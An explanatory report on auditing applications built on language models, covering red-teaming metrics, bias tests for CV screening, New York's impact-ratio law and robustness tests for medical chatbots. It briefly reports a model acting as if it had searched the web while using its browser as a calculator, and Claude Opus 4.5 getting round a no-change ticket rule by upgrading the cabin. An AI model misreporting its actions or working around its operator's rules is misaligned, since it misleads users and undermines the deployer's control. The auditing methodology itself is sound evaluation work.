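# Adapting Model Audits to Applications Built on Large Language Models

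## What a model audit tests and what an application changes

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes replies, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Providers are the companies that build and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, a provider usually tests what it can do, where it makes mistakes and how easily someone can get harmful help from it. Testing of this kind, done before anyone has adapted the model to a particular use, is called a model audit.

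Most people use a language model only through an application, which is a product built on the model, such as a shop's chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants, or a search page that uses a hospital's documents to answer questions. The organisation that runs the product is the deployer. An application audit assesses the whole product by its purpose, its rules and its effects on users. Its findings can be worse or better than those of a model audit. A product can mislead customers even if its model has a good safety record, and other parts of a product can make up for a model's known weaknesses.

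### The parts between the model and the customer

An airline that wants a website assistant for questions about bookings, fares and refunds might pay a provider for access to a general model, which its engineers then add to. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually doesn't see. It might tell the model to be polite, answer only questions about travel with this airline, and pass injury claims to a human. They set up retrieval, so that when a customer asks about a refund, a search program finds the relevant pages of the fare rules and places them in the model's input. They install filters, separate software that checks customers' messages or the model's draft answers and blocks some of them. They may also connect tools, functions that let the model look up a booking or change a flight, which means that a mistake by the model can lead to a wrong action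 as well as a wrong answer.

The airline can go further and have the model fine-tuned, for example on several thousand of its own past chats. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Unlike system prompts, retrieval, filters and tools, it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. An organisation that has a model fine-tuned for it is called a client, and the general model used, already trained to refuse harmful requests, is called the starting model. Fine-tuning can cause safety drift, an unintended change in measured safety behaviour.

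### Red-teaming, bias tests and robustness tests

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two versions of it. In the first, other models wrote a fixed set of hostile prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harm, and OpenAI measured the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts that Astra refused. The usual counterpart to this measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted output or action. In the second version, the attacker holds a conversation with the model, reads its replies and changes tactics. OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. The result depends heavily on the budget, because a model with a 1% chance of failing each independent attempt passes 99%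 of the time when the attacker has one attempt, but only about 37% of the time when the attacker has 100.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both versions, so a sensible audit also measures how often the model declines harmless requests (over-refusal), as OpenAI does. When there are thousands of replies, an automated judge generally decides which are harmful. The judge is a language model or classifier that scores another system's outputs. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework from Singapore's government technology agency, advises organisations to check the judge itself, ideally against human labels.

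Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean audit result proves. If a model produced harmful output on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 independent prompts would have less than a 5% chance of finding no harm. A clean result is much weaker evidence against rarer harms. If an auditor runs 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, and sees no harm, this multiplies the odds that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 0.77, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. Kaur adds that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model, so changing the procedure changes the measured rate even when the model stays the same.

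A bias test checks for differences in how a model treats or describes social groups. One of the best-known is *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each item has a short text, a question and three possible answers. In an example from *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), the text mentions a girl and a boy, and the question is who is bad at maths. Some items include the information needed to answer the question, while others are ambiguous and the correct answer is "unknown".

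BBQ produces two scores, accuracy and a bias score. For items with a definite answer, the bias score is 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the model leans neither way. For ambiguous items, the auditor multiplies this by the error rate. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous items, and 15 of its other 20 answers follow the stereotype, the score is (2 × 15/20 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.1. *MASCRDM* (2026) reports the same quantity multiplied by 100. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains why auditors need to read the results for the two types of item separately: wrong answers to ambiguous items always pick out a social group, while wrong answers to the other items may just show poor comprehension. BBQ also covers only biases found in English-speaking US culture, and its creators warn against using it as evidence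 about other cultures. A correspondence test is closer to an actual decision. The auditor submits otherwise identical cases, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the outcomes.

In a robustness test, the auditor changes the form of a request but not its substance, by adding typing errors or changing the layout or wording. The score is usually the drop in accuracy or the share of answers that change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt format moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an early open model, by up to 76 percentage points. A deployer cannot learn from this experiment how often real customers type in the formats that reduce accuracy.

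### The three-layered blueprint

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) introduced model audits and application audits as separate steps in one process. They reviewed 126 documents on auditing AI systems, held more than 20 interviews and proposed audits on three layers. A governance audit examines the provider's organisation, including its quality management, its records of how it developed the model, and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model's abilities and limits after initial training and before adaptation. An application audit examines the products that others build on the model. Each audit provides information for the others. The airline's auditor should receive a report of the model's known limits and check that the airline has allowed for them, and the airline should send the provider its logs of what went wrong for use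 in the next version.

A general model has countless properties, and no auditor can test them all. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend choosing properties that meet three criteria:

- they are socially and ethically relevant, meaning that they have a direct link to a known risk;
- they are predictably transferable, meaning that they affect the nature of the applications built on the model;
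- they are "meaningfully operationalisable", meaning that existing tools and methods can measure them.

The paper's examples of transferable properties are performance, robustness, information security (how hard it is to extract training data from the model) and truthfulness. For truthfulness it cites TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields, but adds that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. This caveat is a problem for the transferability criterion, because the paper asks auditors to choose properties that carry over but gives them no procedure for finding out which ones do.

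The application audit has two components. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses for which the provider intended the model. If the provider reports that the model is poor at multi-step arithmetic, the airline should not let it calculate partial refunds unaided. In an impact audit, the auditor examines how the outputs affect different groups of users and the environment, regardless of the product's intended purpose. For example, the auditor might check whether passengers who write poor English get their refunds as often as other passengers. Auditors can do part of this work in a test environment before launch, but Mökander and colleagues also want monitoring afterwards, because real conditions differ from test conditions in ways that nobody foresees.

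Discrimination is their main example of a risk that a model audit cannot settle. The audit can expose causes, such as training data that reflects past injustice, but whether a difference in treatment is unjust depends on the setting and local law. An airline may charge a child less than an adult, but an employer who sorted applicants by age would break the law in many countries. A model on its own has no setting, so there is no rule to judge its outputs by. A high BBQ bias score is still a reason to look harder at any application that makes decisions about people, though a low score is weak grounds for clearing one.

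### Writing down a failure rate

Software engineers have long had a way to say when a test result carries over, and Zhao applies it to language models. Let x stand for one possible input, p(x) for the share of all inputs that are x, and q(x) for the probability that the system fails on x. Then

failure rate = Σ p(x) · q(x),

where Σ means that one adds up the product over all inputs. In the simplest textbook case a program always responds to the same input in the same way, and q(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model can answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so here q(x) can lie anywhere between.

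Engineers call the full set of shares p(x) the operational profile. Nobody can list every sentence a customer might type, so the assessor sorts inputs into classes of similar difficulty and estimates each class's share from a usage log, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does.

The result of the formula depends mostly on the weighting by p(x). Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each showed up, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. A test suite designed to find as many faults as possible can therefore give a poor idea of how often the system will fail, although it is useful to the people who repair it.

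An application can change this sum in three ways. Its users send different inputs than the auditors did, which can change p. It can change the system, which can change q. It can also change what counts as a failure, which can change q even when the outputs stay the same.

**Other inputs.** OpenAI's figures show how much the inputs alone can change a result. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.822 for harassment on deliberately difficult prompts, which means that about 18% of replies broke the policy. On a sample resembling ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would do so, a rate about 300 times lower. OpenAI left filters out of this estimate, so they do not explain the gap. OpenAI warns against reading the 18% as a forecast for a product.

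The mix of inputs can also make a model perform worse in an application than in an audit. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Weighting the scores accordingly, it would answer about 87% of questions correctly in an application where nine in ten resemble the easier set, and about 59% with the opposite mix. Some models are less affected. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared results under assumed mixes and found that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable across them. Where q(x) is nearly the same for every kind of input, the mix hardly matters and the model-level figure carries over well to the application.

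A model that does better on hard prompts may not do better in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, while the hard prompts predicted it in 54%, little better than chance. Auditors outside the company don't have these logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, also gave useful if rougher estimates.

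The worst forecast in the same study was for how often GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. The test inputs were realistic, but Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. They calculate that if the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21.

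Added parts can also repair a weakness. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the system prompt of its own chat application largely fixed the problem. A deployer who uses the same model with a different system prompt can't count on that fix. Parts can interfere with one another too, in ways that tests of the model alone would miss. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) describes a retrieval program that fetches an irrelevant document resembling the right one, after which the model writes a confident but unsupported answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that filters built on language models can reverse their verdict on the same exchange when retrieved documents are included with it.

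**An application may define failure differently from a model audit.** In a well-known test, a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and is expected to refuse changes to basic economy tickets, which the airline's rules forbid. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flights, which the test scored as a failure. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic as calling this route insightful and legitimate. An airline that sells these tickets cheaply because they can't be changed may well agree with the test, while another may be delighted with the workaround. An airline can easily settle the matter with more explicit policy wording, which Anthropic says removed the behaviour, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

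Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and careful reply would pass a general safety classifier, but the deployer may still want the chatbot to decline the topic for liability reasons. They also exempt an educational biology chatbot from tests for medical advice, since it is meant to provide medical content. Even general failures take different forms in a product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a model that invents historical facts, which in a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy.

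### From 1% to 8%

The following example uses invented figures for the airline to show how the changes combine. The model audit contains general requests, questions about fares and refunds, and attempts to persuade the model to break a rule.

| Kind of request | Share in model audit | Share in application | Failure rate, bare model | Failure rate, parts added | Failure rate, airline's definition |
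|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 80% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Fares and refunds | 10% | 55% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Attempts to break a rule | 10% | 5% | 1% | 8% | 8% |

In the model audit, the failure rate is 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 5% + 0.10 × 1% = 1%. The airline's customers ask mostly about fares and refunds, where the model is weakest, so the same calculation with their mix of requests gives 3%. The application's added parts raise the rate to 5%, because retrieval sometimes fetches last year's fare rules and a system prompt telling the assistant to be accommodating makes it easier to persuade. The airline also counts as failures two things that the model audit did not: advice on matters outside its business, and correct answers about refunds that omit the deadline. These bring the rate to 8%. Although the model's weights are unchanged, the airline should expect 800 failures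 in 10,000 daily requests, rather than the 100 expected from the model audit.

The steps of two, two and three points depend on the order of the calculation because the changes multiply one another. For example, a fault in retrieval causes more failures when most customers ask questions that need retrieval. This interaction also limits two shortcuts. The airline could reweight the model audit's failure rate for each kind of request by its own traffic, which costs almost nothing and gives 3%. Or it could ask the finished assistant the model audit's questions and score the answers by the airline's own rules, which gives 4%. Both estimates are more accurate than 1%, but each misses at least half of the failures.

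A direct test can be small. Zhao suggests that deployers decide in advance what they want to show. In Zhao's example, a billing assistant passes only if the auditor can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. If the conversations are independent and match the real mix of requests, and the judge is accurate, 119 conversations without a serious failure would meet that standard. An assistant with a true failure rate of 8% would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing this test.

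## Screening job applicants: bias tests

An employer that receives thousands of applications may use a language model to score each CV and pass the best ones to a recruiter. The employer's auditor will often have the provider's score on BBQ or a similar benchmark, but most of the evidence suggests that a good score doesn't mean the tool treats applicants fairly. In a 2026 comparison, ten leading models all had bias scores close to zero on BBQ, yet they behaved very differently when they had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. The studies that found good agreement between tests compared tests that measured nearly the same thing. An auditor therefore has to test the screening tool on CVs.

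### Three kinds of bias test

An association test measures which ideas a model links to a group. The best-known is WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It was designed for word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, and a measure called cosine similarity (cos), which runs from −1 to 1, expresses how close two lists are. To find out whether "engineer" leans male, an auditor compares it with male words such as "brother" and with female words such as "sister":

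s(engineer) = average cos(engineer, male words) − average cos(engineer, female words).

WEAT adds up these values for one list, such as career words, and subtracts the total for another, such as family words. A positive score means the career words lie closer to the male words than the family words do.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, use an imaginary CV filter to explain what this score leaves out. If the filter picks qualified men more often than qualified women, the harm is clear, because qualified women lose interviews. But nobody can tell who is harmed, or how, just from the fact that male names lie closer to "career" than female names do.

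Stereotype questions, such as BBQ's question about whether a girl or a boy is bad at maths, test a model's answers instead. WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations, includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model has to work out who "he" is. A second version replaces "he" with "she", and the correct answer is still the physician. If the model does better on the first version, it is relying on a stereotype about physicians. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls such items "trick tests" because real users would rarely ask a model to guess which of two strangers is better at maths.

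In a correspondence test, each test item is a whole application. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004, when they answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and found that employers' callback rates depended substantially on whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. An auditor can test a screening tool the same way. A known weakness of the method is that names also suggest social class, so the auditor can't attribute a difference in scores to race alone.

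### Associations and decisions

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no correlation between WEAT and bias in applications that held in all settings across hundreds of trained models. They were testing an assumption behind years of work on fairer language technology, that lowering association scores would also reduce bias in applications. They trained word embeddings in English and Spanish and deliberately made them more or less biased. They then used each version to build either a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to or a hate speech detector, and measured whether it made more errors for one group than for another. The clearest relationship was in the English pronoun task, but it appeared with only one of two methods of making embeddings.

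Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two sides of this comparison had measured different biases. For example, one of the WEAT word lists was about school subjects, while the pronoun task was about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took WEAT's words from WinoBias. The correlations between WEAT and bias in the pronoun task ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 with these matched lists, whereas they had ranged from −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists.

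This is the best evidence that a quick test of a model can predict bias in an application, but the case was very favourable because, once the words matched, both tests checked whether occupation names were linked to "he" or "she". For hate speech detection, the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the application test even where the correlation is high, because embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap in the pronoun task.

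Today's language models can be tested for associations by asking them directly. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared models' answers with their decisions, including hiring decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight models divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for people with a given surname. The same models then scored 192 invented profiles for jobs, academic places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed between versions.

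Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The largest gap was 62 points, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the decisions, however, Gemini and four other models treated the two groups almost identically, with differences reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise and showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and decision across models was 0.201 (p = 0.633), but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to establish whether the two are related. The individual results still show that a strong association can exist without a measurable effect on decisions.

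The study also found that Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when the profile included any surname than when it had no name, an effect that an association test could not have revealed. The reduction was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An employer that removes names from only some CVs could therefore create a difference between applicants that has little to do with which names they have.

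### BBQ scores and hiring choices

Lum and colleagues compared stereotype questions with tasks that people actually give language models. They asked seven models to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and exercises for English learners, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. They counted how often the person was male or female, and calculated three measures of bias for both these texts and the stereotype questions.

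The middle-sized of the three Llama 2 models was the least biased on all three measures in the trick tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from picking a model at random. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories was little guide to bias in language exercises. None of the tasks involved hiring, and the models are old, but if bias in one writing task doesn't predict bias in another, there is little reason to expect a quiz to predict bias in CV screening.

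In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and included a hiring task. They ran ten tests for bias about gender and occupation on the same ten models. Eight tests detected bias. The other two, including BBQ, detected almost none because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer. In the hiring task, the model had to choose between two equally good candidates.

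The scores of four models show how little the tests had in common. Positive scores mean a model favoured men or followed the stereotype, and negative scores in the hiring column mean it favoured women.

| Model | BBQ | Descriptions of people | WinoBias | Hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
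| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

An employer who compared these models on BBQ would see no difference, but Qwen's hiring score corresponds to choosing the woman about 11 times in 12, while Mistral chose men and women equally often. However, Mistral showed by far the most stereotyping of the ten models on WinoBias.

Guey and colleagues measured the overall agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the eight tests that detected bias, W was 0.07, slightly below the average of 0.12 that random rankings would produce (p = 0.83). The ten models may have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six older or smaller ones. Several tests then became more consistent with themselves, but they still didn't agree with one another. This suggests that the tests measure different things, although with so few models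 the study could have missed weak agreement.

The models even favoured different groups in different tests. They tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely and to overcorrect when they had to pick a person. This pattern was strongest for social class. Models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people leaned mildly towards class stereotypes.

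These hiring results do not predict how a real screening tool would behave either. The task had only 12 items, and the researchers estimate that it would need about 38 to rank such similar models reliably. It also made models choose between equal candidates, whereas many screening tools score one applicant at a time. In another of the ten tests, models answered yes or no about a single person, and the average gender difference was zero. An auditor should therefore test pairs of candidates if the tool ranks them against each other, and single CVs if it scores them separately.

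Bias tests need to count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every choice in the gender version of the hiring task, and both it and GPT-5.2 declined to choose between candidates by age. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals next to the bias score. Counting a refusal as the least biased answer would improve a model's score for not answering, and counting it as neutral would treat a policy of declining as a measured bias of zero. In a screening tool, a refusal can leave an applicant without a score, so the auditor also needs to find out what happens to that application.

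### Correspondence tests with agents

Besides scoring CVs, a screening tool may work as an agent, taking steps of its own such as asking an applicant for another document or booking an interview. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a correspondence test for such systems. In its hiring part, models decide whether to advance a candidate and give a score from 0 to 100. Each of 24 invented profiles appears under six kinds of name, which suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Two further parts cover lending and medical triage.

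The first version of the paper reported substantial disparity, a finding the researchers have since withdrawn. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each kind of name, with the gap between two scores for an identical profile. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are, even if all of them vary purely by chance. For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio is 2.534 ÷ 1.128, or about 2.25, so chance explains nearly all of the original result. Any auditor who compares several groups can make the same mistake. Comparing the six scores with six scores for an identical profile avoids it.

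In their revised study, Morla and colleagues divided 7,909 decisions by four models into 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. In four of these, all in hiring, scores depended on the kind of name more consistently than chance would explain. Names that suggested white men scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The effect was much smaller than the random variation between two runs on the same profile. The study used only five names for each group, so it can't fully separate the effect of a group from that of individual names.

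Telling a model to reason step by step, or to imagine a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, did not consistently increase the differences between groups. The models also did not ask for more information about some groups than about others. The second result matters because an agent could disadvantage an applicant by demanding extra evidence before making the same decision.

However, the "agents" in this study were single model calls. They could request more information but never received any, and they carried out no actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that searches the web for an applicant's former employer and finds more about some people than about others. To test such an agent, an auditor would have to run the complete system on matched applications and compare its searches, messages and bookings as well as its final scores.

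Morla and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A correspondence test should therefore use the employer's own system prompt, a real job description and full-length CVs.

### Where artificial tests work

Auditors need invented CVs because they can't wait for thousands of real applicants before testing a tool. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, offer some support for using artificial text. They asked models questions such as whether a sentence was positive about a politician, using sentences whose wording determined the right answer, and changed only the name. They did this with sentences written by a model and with sentences from real sources such as news articles and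 social media posts. For the two Llama models in their main comparison, bias scores from the two kinds of text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98.

This result is compatible with the failures of BBQ and WEAT, because the artificial and real sentences were used for the same task with the same names. When the researchers changed the task, the biases changed. Financial companies, for example, got better scores than average when models judged the quality of their products, and worse scores when models judged whether they had broken rules. The researchers also rewrote the real sentences to remove details that might give away the name, which made the comparison easier. The study covered politicians, parties, companies and news sources, so its correlations are not estimates for CVs. But they suggest that an invented CV is a better substitute for a real one than a general question about men and women.

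### New York City's impact ratio

New York City requires a different kind of test. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The central figure is the impact ratio:

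impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

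The law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors often compare the result with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 US federal hiring guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule does not account for chance, which matters in small samples. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of group. With 100 applicants in each of two groups, one group's ratio would fall below 0.80 about 11% of the time.

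Morla and colleagues, for example, found an impact ratio below 0.80 in only one of their 34 combinations. In that combination, the model advanced 50.0% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. With 24 profiles run twice each, those rates represent 24 and 31 out of 48 decisions. One more decision to advance a profile with a white man's name would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

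The impact ratio has an advantage over a benchmark score for testing an application because it covers the whole tool, including its system prompt and cut-off score. When the auditor uses records of the employer's own applicants, the ratio also reflects the CVs that the tool receives. But an employer that has not yet used the tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, who may have applied for quite different jobs.

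Reviews of the law's enforcement found that few people see these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer with a poor impact ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

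In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### A tool that passes one test and fails the other

Even a properly calculated and published impact ratio can miss discrimination. In this invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and group B has stronger CVs. The tool takes five points off any CV with a name typical of group B, then advances everyone who scores at least 70. The auditor submits every CV twice, once under each kind of name.

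| CVs | Advance under a group A name | Advance under a group B name |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from group A | 50 | 38 |
| 100 from group B | 60 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 83 |

In real use, with applicants' own names on their CVs, the tool advances 50 people from group A and 45 from group B. The impact ratio is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90, which is above 0.80. In the correspondence test, changing the name changes the outcome for 27 of the 200 CVs, each time to the disadvantage of group B. When the two groups have identical CVs, the ratio is 83 ÷ 110, or 0.75. Fifteen people in group B lose their chance of an interview because of their names. The impact ratio from real use does not reveal this because it compares groups whose CVs differ in strength.

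A tool can also have a low impact ratio but show no bias in a correspondence test. Suppose another tool ignores names but takes points off for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. It advances 50 people from group A and 35 from group B, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The correspondence test detects no difference because changing the name leaves the gaps in place. Whether the deduction is unfair depends on whether gaps predict performance in this job, which neither test measures.

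An auditor therefore needs both tests. If the tool fails only the correspondence test, the employer should look for the effect of names or other signs of group membership. If only the impact ratio is low, the employer should find out which requirement excludes people and whether the job needs it. Both results apply to the version tested and may no longer hold after the provider updates the model or the employer fine-tunes it.

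### Testing from inside the model

A correspondence test can also miss bias because the change it makes is too weak. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases by changing a model's activations instead of its input. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They used texts with strongly gendered language to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to gender. They then removed explicit mentions of gender from a job application, pushed the activations towards "female" or "male" in small steps and measured how much the decision changed.

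The researchers tested this on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. In the credit task, they gave 1,000 descriptions of loan applicants to Llama-3.1-8B. When they changed only the stated gender, the predicted probability of bad credit was 0.7 percentage points higher for men than for women. When they changed the model's activations instead, the difference was 5.1 points. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found little bias in most models, so the internal test does not indicate bias in every case.

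An internal change might have no equivalent in real applications, so the researchers tested this by adding first names to the loan descriptions. The difference rose to 4.3 points with names used almost entirely by one sex, close to the internal result. It was between 0.5 and 1.3 points with a broader mix of names. The model was already sensitive to gender, but the word "female" or "male" in a list of personal details had barely triggered that sensitivity.

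Interpreting the size of an internal result requires more caution. Saul-7B, a model for legal work, predicted whether a defendant should be convicted on the basis of a single utterance. Changing the dialect from white mainstream English to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. Changing the model's activations gave a difference of 19.7 points, but only 4.6 points when the researchers derived the direction for race from another set of texts. Both activation results point towards more convictions for Black defendants, but neither can be used to estimate how many more there would be in practice.

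This method requires access to the model's weights and activations. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has that access. One that pays to use a provider's closed model usually doesn't, and would have to ask the provider to run the test. The credit experiment also suggests a partial substitute that needs no such access. An auditor can use the names most strongly associated with a group and add other clues that real CVs contain, such as membership of a women's professional association. If scores change only when several clues appear together, a test that swaps one ambiguous name would have missed the bias.

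## Medical advice to the public: robustness tests and tests with real users

In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was that they wanted information before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. An auditor of such a chatbot can keep the basic design of a robustness test but needs new kinds of alteration and a new way of scoring the answers. Even with these changes, the test does not involve real users. In a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public, many correct answers were lost in the exchange between the model and the person.

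### Messages that patients might write

A robustness test built on exam questions poorly represents the messages patients send. Patients most need to know whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. Medical staff call this decision triage. Under-triage means advice that is less urgent than it should be, and over-triage means advice that is more urgent than it should be.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) built a robustness test for triage. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out conditions for which gender matters medically, then made nine altered versions of each text. Typing errors and stray spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers. Hesitant wording represented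 people anxious about their health, and dramatic wording represented people who tend to exaggerate. Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, or changed the punctuation or capital letters.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version. The smaller Llama model then labelled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or referral.

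To allow for random variation, the researchers also sent the original messages several times. They subtracted how often the advice changed between identical messages from how often it changed after an alteration. For example, if advice changed in 10% of repeats and 17% of altered messages, they would attribute 7 percentage points to the alteration. The table gives some of their results for whether the patient should manage at home, in percentage points above the rate for identical messages.

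| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases with a reliable answer from a clinician, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Averaged over all nine alterations, advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than it did for identical messages, and wrong changes towards managing at home were about 4 points more common. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figure of about 7 points counts changes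 in both directions.

Overall accuracy did not change, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed these errors. Most alterations changed the models' advice on whether to come in for a visit more often for women than for men. They also led the models to wrongly tell women more often than men that they didn't need a visit. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed all signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared the patients it took for women with those it took for men.

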